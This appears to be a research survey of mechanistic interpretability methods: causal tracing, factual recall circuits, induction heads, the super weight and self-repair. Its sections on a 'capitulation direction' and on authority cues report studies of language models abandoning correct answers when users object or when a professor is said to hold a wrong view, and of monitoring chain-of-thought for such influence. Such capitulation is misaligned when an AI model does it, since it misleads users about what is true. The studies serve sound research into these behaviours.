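Instead of adding noise, researchers can replace the subject with a similar one, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Restoring five MLPs at a time at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a barely noticeable one with a swapped subject. When the number of MLPs restored at once was varied, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject.

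One explanation is that noise disrupts more than the model's information about the subject. Zhang and Nanda looked for such disruption in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. Certain heads normally attend mostly to "Mary" (0.58 on average) and copy the name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda swapped a name, the heads still behaved this way, but with the roles of "Mary" and "John" reversed. When they added noise instead, the heads attended almost equally to "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21).

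Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention then recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had also disrupted something else that restoring these heads did not repair, as in the AND circuit.

Swapping one subject for another reveals only components that carry the difference between them. When the Colosseum replaces the Eiffel Tower, restoring a component that encodes "famous European landmark" has no effect, because both subjects share that property. Noise removes this shared information too, so some of the extra height of the noise peak could come from relevant components that the swap misses. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory. Noise also does not always give the sharper peak, since swapping gave a sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

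The choice of score affects which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of restoring MLPs over all layers, then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues used probability as their score, which favours the last subject token under both kinds of corruption. When the corruption is noise and the score is logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger total effect. The claim that recall happens at the *last* subject token therefore depends partly on the choice of score.

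Measuring effects by probability also makes harmful components hard to detect, because probability can't fall below zero. This is why Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two heads that suppress "Mary". After the swap, the probability of "Mary" was only 3%, so no head could lower it by more than 3 points. Restoring the missed head lowered it by 2.2 points, which was below their detection threshold of about 2.7.

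Logit difference can err in the opposite direction, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. Suppose that on a prompt about the Space Needle the logits are 12 for "Seattle" and 6 for "Paris", and that swapping in the Eiffel Tower reverses them, so the difference falls from 6 to −6. If a patch into the Eiffel Tower run disrupts the model and both logits drop to 5, the difference rises to zero. By this score the patch has restored half of the behaviour, although it added no information about Seattle. Checking the logits separately would show that the "Seattle" logit fell from 6 to 5.

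Restoring several layers together makes peaks larger. When Zhang and Nanda restored MLPs one at a time under noise, they found only a weak peak, at layer 15. When they restored windows of three, five and ten layers at once, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects.

They suggest two reasons. Restoring a whole window may keep corrupted information from re-entering partway through, and the layers may jointly do something that none of them does alone. If two MLPs formed an AND gate, for instance, restoring either one alone would score zero, while restoring both would score 100%.

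Using windows of layers also makes the location less precise. If one MLP produced the whole effect, every window containing it would show the effect, so with windows of ten layers the peak would be ten layers wide. Ten MLPs that each contributed a little could produce a similar peak, so we can't distinguish the two cases from a window plot alone.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where a suitable pair exists, scoring by logit difference, and restoring single layers before trying windows. Practice still varies. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses the original noise. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) scores the logit of the true answer against that of a false one, such as "Virginia" against "Milan" for the location of a Virginia state road.

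### A restored state brings earlier work with it

Causal tracing restores an activation saved from a clean run, so that activation already reflects what earlier components did in that run. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If we corrupt the prompt with random words, restoring the neuron's clean output brings back "Prize" even though the head is still processing the wrong words.

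The effect is stronger for the residual stream because the state after layer 15 includes the contributions of layers 0 to 15. The state's 8.7-point effect therefore reflects the combined contributions of those layers and doesn't show that layer 15 computed anything.

An invented network illustrates the difference. Its subject is a single token, and only two components matter: the MLP in layer 2, which looks up the landmark's city, and attention in layer 5, which copies the city to the last token. The table shows how much of the answer returns when we restore different activations at the subject token.

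| What we restore | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the layer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with the MLPs held at their corrupted outputs | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Output of the layer's MLP only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row shows where the information is available. The score is high from layer 1, where the state contains only the landmark's name, until attention in layer 5 has read the state. Three of the four layers that score 100% contribute nothing. The second row shows Meng and colleagues' severing test, where the step from 0% to 100% shows that an MLP in layer 2 did something essential. The third row identifies that MLP directly.

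Even the third row can mislead in a less tidy network. Suppose the MLP in layer 3 made the city signal ten times as strong, and later layers did not respond to anything weaker. Restoring that MLP's output would bring back the answer, even though the MLP only amplified what layer 2 looked up and its weights contained no link between the Space Needle and Seattle. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the related point that patching finds where a signal starts to affect the output, including sites that only route or collect it.

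Path patching can separate some of these cases because it changes what only one chosen component receives, while ordinary patching changes what every later component receives. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish a component that affects the output *through* a second one from a component that affects the output directly while the second adjusts the strength of that effect. Ordinary patching gives the same result for both.

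### Factual recall in several stages

If a high restoration effect can mean that information is passing through, we need other experiments to find out what happens to it on the way. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed the information through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model completes correctly.

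The first experiment blocked attention from the last token to selected earlier tokens, over several layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation ("is in downtown"), in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation before the subject.

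To see what the subject's state contains, researchers converted it into scores for every word, as the model normally does only after the final layer. For Iron Man, the top 50 words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, almost half of the top words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Setting ten consecutive early MLPs to zero reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. Part of the reduction may come from using zero as the substitute, but the difference between MLPs and attention is large.

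The state at the subject token holds many facts, and the one that answers the prompt ranked only about 1,000th on average. Attention in the upper layers then selected it. For 68% of the facts, at least one attention block wrote an update at the last token whose top word was the model's answer, compared with 31% for MLPs. In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, the weights of a single head already linked the subject to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads.

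Geva and colleagues describe three steps: early MLPs add many facts about the subject to its representation, the relation reaches the last token, and attention heads extract the fact that matches the relation. This explains the early and late sites as stages of one process. It also conflicts with the view that the middle MLPs alone store the fact, because MLPs in lower layers supply much of the information and the weights of attention heads contain some of the links between subjects and answers. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a similar sequence as the standard account.

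Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up the Facts* that the last stage consists of several mechanisms. They gave Pythia-2.8b prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and measured how much each component directly raised the logits of the right answer and of related wrong answers.

| Mechanism | What it promotes in this example |
|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome", whatever the question |
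| Relation heads | Many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain", whatever the landmark |
| Mixed heads | Both kinds of word, with a preference for the right answer |
| MLPs at the last token | Many countries, with no preference for the right one |

The model outputs "Italy" because all four mechanisms promote it, while "Rome" and "Spain" each get support from only some of them. Most of the mechanisms could not produce the right answer alone. The subject heads promote attributes of the subject even when the question is about something else. For example, one of them promotes "basketball" when the question is about Michael Jordan's country.

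Whether components seem to cooperate or to contribute independently can depend solely on the score used to measure their effects. Chughtai and colleagues use the example of testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit of "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant 1.5 is added to the logit of "false". The logit of "true" is therefore 0.5 higher than that of "false" for 6, and 0.5 lower for 4 or 9. Measured by logits, the two circuits' contributions add up, and restoring either circuit has an effect of 1. Measured by accuracy, the circuits form an AND gate, so restoring either one alone has no effect.

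These findings also show that the original causal traces can miss relation heads. Relation heads promote countries regardless of the landmark, so their output is much the same whether or not the landmark is corrupted. Restoring that output changes almost nothing, even though it contributes to the answer "Italy". When Chughtai and colleagues patched the top few relation heads, average performance did not fall. To find such heads by patching, we would have to corrupt the relation instead of the subject.

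The evidence for four mechanisms is narrower than the evidence for the early site. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. Most of their results measure direct effects, not total effects. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but studied those models only briefly.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) extends the additive picture to facts that change over time, such as who held an office in a given year. In four models, the year affects the answer by two routes. It changes the subject's state, which attention heads then read, and it also reaches the last token directly, where MLPs turn it into a preference for the right answer. The contributions add up, and most questions use both routes, which would help explain why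 blocking one path can leave an answer intact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues that retrieval is even less localised.

The balance between the two routes varies from question to question. A trace averaged over many questions could therefore show two moderately important sites even if some answers depended almost entirely on one site and some on the other.

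## Which behaviours have been traced to a single component, and which have not?

Factual recall happens in several stages at several sites, so no single component is responsible for it. Other behaviours seem more likely to depend on a single component. Researchers have found attention heads that copy repeated text, a single weight that a whole model depends on, and a direction linked to giving up correct answers. Each can be judged for necessity, sufficiency, specificity and privilege.

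### Induction heads

Suppose a story introduces "Ada Quill" and later reaches "Ada" again. A language model can predict "Quill", even if the name never appeared in its training data, by looking up what followed "Ada" the first time. Two attention heads in different layers do this together. The earlier head copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "Quill" holds the information that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", the later head, called the induction head, uses this information to attend to the position of "Quill" and raises the logit of "Quill".

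Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the model can't be relying on memorised phrases. The test involves no ablation, so it identifies the heads without assuming that they matter to the model's behaviour.

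Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, a model's improvement at predicting a text as it reads more of it. They measured in-context learning as the gap between the loss on the 50th token and the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) during a short period early in training, the same period in which induction heads formed. One-layer models never developed much of a gap, as they have no earlier layer to hold the head that an induction head depends on. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token by itself, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too.

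"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" ablated attention heads in small attention-only models and attributed almost all of the models' in-context learning to induction heads. These models have no MLPs, so in-context learning is essentially a sum of the heads' contributions, which makes the ablations easy to interpret. In models with MLPs, part of the effect could come from interactions between attention and MLP layers.

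"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its largest models, only that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. It also offers a rival explanation, that the same period of training may be when a model first learns to combine heads from different layers, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at once.

Larger models also give reason to doubt that each head has only one function. In a model with 13 billion weights, one head that copies random sequences also tracks a sentence across its English, French and German versions. Another such head puts about 65% of its attention on the right earlier examples in an invented classification task. Describing these heads as copying repeated text is therefore correct but incomplete.

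Later ablation studies include some models with MLPs. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of these models.

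The results differ when the behaviour is learning a task from examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task, in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. A prompt might list pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then give "early" for the model to complete. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts, and measured how much more likely the model became to give the right answer.

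In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads for induction did not overlap with the top 2% for function vectors, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two measures were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector measure. Ablating induction heads may therefore also disable part of the function-vector mechanism.

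Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by ablating each kind of head while sparing the top heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating the induction heads then reduced accuracy on the example tasks about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating the function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. On the older measure, which compares the loss at token 500 with the loss at token 50, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, though less clearly as size increased. Much of the disagreement with the earlier study therefore arises because "in-context learning" refers to two different behaviours.

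The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected those heads by their causal effect on example tasks and induction heads by their attention to random tokens, then scored both on example tasks. They used different tasks for selection and scoring, which removes only part of this advantage. The result still shows that induction heads do not have a special role in every kind of in-context learning. As a group, they are necessary for using repeated text, at least in small models, and they depend on earlier heads to do it.

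### The super weight

Changing a single weight can have a much larger effect. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero, and the model began to produce gibberish. The table shows the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text and its average accuracy on seven standard tests. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 6 corresponds to choosing among six equally likely tokens.

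| Intervention on Llama-7B | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Zero the super weight | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Zero the 7,000 largest other weights | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Zero the super weight, restore the activation it produces | 721 | 50.1% |

The super weight belongs to an MLP in an early layer. It multiplies an activation that is already large, which produces a very large value in one coordinate of the residual stream. That value persists through the later layers at the same position and size, whatever the prompt. Without the super weight, the model shifts probability to common function words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the weight set to zero, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

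Like the component that always outputs 10, the super weight supplies a constant that later layers depend on. But restoring the activation recovered only about two fifths of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in some other way.

The effect occurs in several models. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed between one and six weights at the published locations in each of five models, and perplexity rose enormously in all five. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions was a less reliable sign of the damage, because a broken model can still rank four fixed answers fairly well. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 25.1%, which is roughly chance. In OLMo-7B, it fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, although perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024.

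They found no effect in five other models and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But in those models they chose the weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues looked for the spikes in activation that a super weight produces. The result shows that a large weight need not be a super weight, but the five models could still have super weights.

Two further experiments on OLMo-1B bear on whether the super weight has any special role, beyond the fact that removing it harms the model. In *Superweight Surgery*, an informal experiment, a small trained patch recovered about 93% of the performance lost by removing the weight, without relearning its original value. The trained network needs that weight, but another small change can largely compensate for its loss. Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 super-weight positions on science questions, and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%.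 Training the same number of random positions in the same matrices raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, although they ran this control only once.

The super weight is necessary for almost everything the model does, so it isn't specific to any one behaviour. Removing it does far more damage than removing thousands of other large weights together. A researcher who removed it and tested only arithmetic, or only French, would see a huge effect and could easily conclude, wrongly, that they had found where the model handles arithmetic or French.

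### A direction linked to giving up a correct answer

Language models often drop a correct answer when a user objects to it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind this behaviour in eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Each model answered trivia questions from a pool of 568 and then received an objection, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The other objections cited an expert, expressed disappointment, or appealed to what other people think. When the first answer was right, the case counted as a flip if the model then committed to a wrong answer and as a hold if it kept the right one.

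Some questions are simply easier than others, and a direction fitted carelessly could pick up difficulty instead of capitulation. They therefore used the set $Q$ of questions on which a model flipped under some objections and held under others, and averaged the difference within each question:

$$v = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(\bar{h}_q^{\text{flip}} - \bar{h}_q^{\text{hold}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{h}_q^{\text{flip}}$ is the average residual stream at the last prompt token when the model is about to flip on question $q$, and $\bar{h}_q^{\text{hold}}$ is the average when it is about to hold.

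Before ablating the direction, the researchers required it to pass a validation test they had fixed in advance. They refitted the direction with one question left out, scored that question's cases by how far they lay along it, and repeated this for every question. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flip scores higher than a randomly chosen hold, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A direction passed if it reached 0.70 and beat directions fitted to shuffled labels. No direction passed in the five models with fewer than 7 billion weights. Qwen-7B scored 0.778, Qwen-14B 0.720 and Llama-8B 0.710.

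They then ablated the direction from the residual stream at every layer in three of the models and asked them new questions.

| Model | Gate score | Flips before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632, fails | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.778, passes | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-8B | 0.710, passes | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

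In Qwen-7B, flips fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, a drop of about a quarter. The share of replies that committed to no answer also fell, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so more frequent evasion does not explain the drop. The direction therefore appears to contribute to capitulation in that model, but it is not necessary for the behaviour as a whole, since nearly three quarters of the flips remained.

Aamir and Bin Adil use Qwen-1.5B, where the direction failed the gate, as a negative control. If ablating that direction had also reduced flips, the intervention might just be disturbing the model. They report that this ablation "moves nothing", but the interval is too wide to support that conclusion, because it includes a drop of 4.8 points, the same as the effect in Qwen-7B. The control also comes from a different model, so removing random directions from Qwen-7B would have tested more directly whether the direction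 ablated there matters more than others.

The result for Llama-8B is more informative because its interval excludes a drop as large as 4.8 points, even though the model's direction passed the gate. Aamir and Bin Adil infer that how well a direction predicts flips determines whether ablating it matters, and they expect no effect in Qwen-14B, which they did not ablate. This is only a reasonable guess, because it rests on three models, two of them from one family. The direction in the smallest model predicted flips better than the shuffled labels did, yet ablating it had no clear effect, as can happen with probes.

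The direction may partly encode the wording of the objection, because each question was paired with each type of objection only once, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types. As a check, the study fitted a separate direction for each type, and in Qwen-7B these were all positively aligned, though some only weakly. The study did not test sufficiency by adding the direction to see whether it makes a model give in, and it did not measure what else the ablation changes.

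They contrast their result with refusal of harmful requests, which depends largely on a single direction.

### The influence of an authority cue

A related behaviour, choosing a wrong answer because an expert is said to believe it, is easier to detect but has been harder to locate. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) told DeepSeek-14B that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, chose the professor's answer on 112 of 398 questions. It answered 48 of those 112 correctly when the professor was not mentioned, so the mention plausibly caused those 48 errors.

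Detecting this requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Another language model, given the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the answer key, correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced test. A rule based only on the final answer also classified all 22 correctly.

To look for a site, Li and colleagues patched activations from the run without the cue into the run with it. They measured restoration as

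$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}$$

where $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the professor's answer. They set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A site responsible for the cue's influence should give more restoration in cases where the cue changed the answer than in control cases where it did not. They ran seven tests:

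1. Compare changed cases with controls matched on question and subject.
2. Check whether the effect reflects only the position of the suggested answer.
3. Repeat that check after the model has finished reasoning.
4. Choose candidate layers on one part of the data and test them on another.
5. Scan six layers and the last 24 token positions for sites that separate changed cases from controls.
6. Patch the sites that the scan picked out.
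7. Test whether sites chosen this way work on cases left out of the choice.

Restoration was greater in the changed cases only in the scan of 144 combinations of layer and position. A scan that large is likely to turn up some promising sites by chance, and these sites failed both follow-up tests.

Li and colleagues suggest that susceptibility to authority may be distributed and depend on context, with no single direction or site that carries it, or that a compact mechanism may exist that their methods were too limited to find. They don't choose between these explanations, and the way they measured restoration makes the second hard to dismiss.

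Suppose the cue moves the margin $m$ from 4 to −4 in a changed case, and from 4 to 3 in a control, where the model still answers correctly. If a patch raises the margin by 1 in both, restoration is 1/8 in the changed case and 1/1 in the control, so the same change appears to help the control eight times as much. A patch that raised both margins by 3 would score 3/8 in the changed case and only 1 in the control, because restoration is capped at 1. Controls can therefore score higher even if the patched site carries the cue's influence. Li and colleagues caution that a negative difference between the groups is not direct evidence of a weaker mechanism in the changed cases.

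The scan also covered only the last 24 positions. The professor's opinion comes before the question and fell outside that range, so the scan would have missed a site that mattered at those early tokens. Restoring one site at a time would also miss components that work only in combination. The seven tests are good evidence against a single conspicuous site near the end of the input, but weak evidence that the influence is spread throughout the model.

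### Modular addition

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a much smaller network, a one-layer transformer, to add numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, so 9 plus 5 is 2 modulo 12. They reverse-engineered the network's whole calculation and found that it was spread out but compact.

The network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The calculation has three steps:

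1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, represents the inputs $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
2. Attention and the MLP multiply these values together, which gives the angle of the sum, for instance through $\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$.
3. The output weights compare that angle with the angle of every possible answer $c$.

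Up to the weight given to each frequency, the logit of an answer comes to

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a + b - c)\big)$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

The embedding, attention, MLP and output weights each perform part of the addition, and the MLP's part is spread over hundreds of neurons. Ablating one block at a time would show that every block is necessary, but would not single one out. The solution is more compact when described by frequency, because the network relied on only five of 56 possible frequencies. Removing any one of the five made its predictions worse, while keeping only those five did no harm.

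Addition modulo 11 with frequencies 1 and 3 is a smaller case that shows why the network needs more than one frequency. Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer a logit of 1 and its two neighbours 0.84, so the right answer leads by 0.16. Frequency 3 alone gives the same lead, but over the answers four places away. With both frequencies, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer 0.70, a lead of 1.30. Each frequency gives low scores to the wrong answers that the other scores highest, so removing either one cuts the lead by almost nine tenths.

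The five frequencies are necessary and, together, sufficient. They are privileged over the other 51, though networks trained from different starting weights settle on different frequencies. Specificity means little here because the network was trained on only one task.

### What separates the successes

| Candidate | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Specific? | Privileged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | As a group, in small models | Only with earlier heads | Partly | Not for learning tasks from examples |
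| Super weight | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Capitulation direction in Qwen-7B | For about a quarter of flips | Not tested | Hardly tested | Not tested against other directions |
| Site for the authority cue | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Five frequencies in modular addition | Yes | Yes, together | Only one task | Yes |

Induction heads and the modular-addition frequencies are more convincing explanations than the others because researchers could state what calculation each performs, and so could make predictions beyond the ablation itself. If induction heads need an earlier head, one-layer models should lack them, and changing the architecture to remove that need should bring in-context learning back. Both predictions held. Nobody has a comparable account of what the capitulation direction computes, and researchers searching for the authority cue looked for any site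 with a large enough effect. A large effect does not make an explanation good, since the super weight has by far the largest effect for its size and explains no particular behaviour.

In both successes, the researchers also used a unit that fitted the calculation. They used a pair of heads for induction and, for addition, a set of frequencies that no individual neuron or layer matches. Both behaviours follow one rule that applies to every input, but deferring to a professor may not. A model could defer on a history question by giving less weight to what it recalls and on a physics question by reworking the argument. A test that averages over the two would find no shared location.

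Small networks gave the clearest results, but that may be because researchers can check them thoroughly. Even in a small network, a narrow task can depend on more than one component. For example, GPT-2 small uses several kinds of attention head to choose between "John" and "Mary".

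## Why can removing an important component change little?

A component can contribute a lot to an answer even if ablating it barely changes that answer, because later components may change their outputs in response. Researchers call this self-repair.

Suppose a head in layer 9 adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer. We ablate it, and a head in layer 11 now adds 1.4 more than before, so the logit falls by only 0.6. The first head's direct effect is 2.0 and its total effect is 0.6. Someone who saw only the ablation result would credit the head with less than a third of what it adds. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the gap as

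$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the answer's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Here it is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4.

Two arrangements can produce these numbers. The later head may be a backup, which adds nothing to the logit in a normal run but adds 1.4 when the first head is removed. Or it may be a counterweight, which normally subtracts 1.4 in response to the first head's output and stops when that output is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) draws the same distinction with a toy model. The table shows the two heads' combined contribution to the logit.

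| | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads working | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| First head ablated | 1.4 | 0 |
| Later head ablated | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the first head lowers the logit by 0.6 in both columns. That is a fair measure if the later head is a counterweight, because the two heads together contributed only 0.6 in the normal run, but it is misleading if the later head is a backup, because the first head then supplied the whole 2.0. Ablating the later head alone distinguishes the two cases, because the logit stays the same if that head is a backup and rises by 1.4 if it is a counterweight.

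### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across backups while working out how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about John and Mary, where the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. The task is known as indirect object identification. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes:

- Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
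- Induction heads detect the same thing by another route, with the help of previous-token heads.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to steer later heads' attention away from "John".
- Three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name movers push against the name they attend to.
- Eight backup name movers take on the copying when the main name movers are missing.

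To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the names' identities but keeps the grammar. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John", which averaged 3.56 before the ablation, fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that had begun to affect the output directly and labelled the eight strongest as backups.

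The label fits some of these heads better than others. In a normal run, four of them already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied "John".

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal of the name movers on their own prompts. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups' response causes part of the repair.

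### Self-repair in other models and on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues tested a model from the Chinchilla family with 7 billion weights, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts.

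McGrath and colleagues had expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output, but for most prompts and layers the direct effect was larger. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout might still contribute to it in GPT-2.

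Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text and also tested other models, including Llama-7B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Ablation results therefore can't be corrected by a standard factor, such as dividing every loss by 0.3.

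They traced some of the repair to the model's final normalisation. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor shrinks to $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

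If the answer's logit was 20, the head supplied 2.0 of it, and $S/S' = 1.02$, removing the head leaves a logit of $18 \times 1.02 = 18.36$. The logit falls by 1.64 instead of 2.0. Dividing by $S'$ instead of $S$ makes up the other 0.36, without any later head or MLP changing its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate the contribution of normalisation at about 30%, and say this is a rough indication. Their paper describes it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. In the example with a direct effect of 2.0 and a repair of 1.4, normalisation would contribute 0.6 by the first description and 0.42 by the second.

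Neurons in the last MLP supply another part of the repair. In Llama-7B, the strongest of that layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of the strongest neurons were counterweights. Rushing and Nanda give no overall share for neurons because the figure changed too easily with the set-up. The neurons involved also vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to repair on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest.

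### Does a backup switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on during self-repair. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion weights judge statements as true or false, and found one or two MLP neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They moved these neurons' outputs in steps from their value on one statement towards their value on a matched statement with the opposite verdict, rather than deleting them. At each step, they measured how much a later component $r$ supported the right verdict.

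A backup that waits for a failure should show no change at first and then a rise. Ahmad and colleagues found something close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, −1 when the neurons have the values of the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so their support for the verdict grew as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two settings in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

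This is good evidence that these components respond in proportion to the signal. It is weaker evidence of how common counterweights are, because Ahmad and colleagues only considered components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. A negative slope also doesn't prove that a component opposes the answer in a normal run. A head that adds 0.5 normally and 1.5 when the signal is gone has a slope of −1 but helps in both cases. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads tested followed the line, all with negative slopes, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. But the backups that Gong and colleagues measured had a combined direct contribution of +0.57 before any ablation, so at least some of them probably help in a normal run and help more when the name movers are missing.

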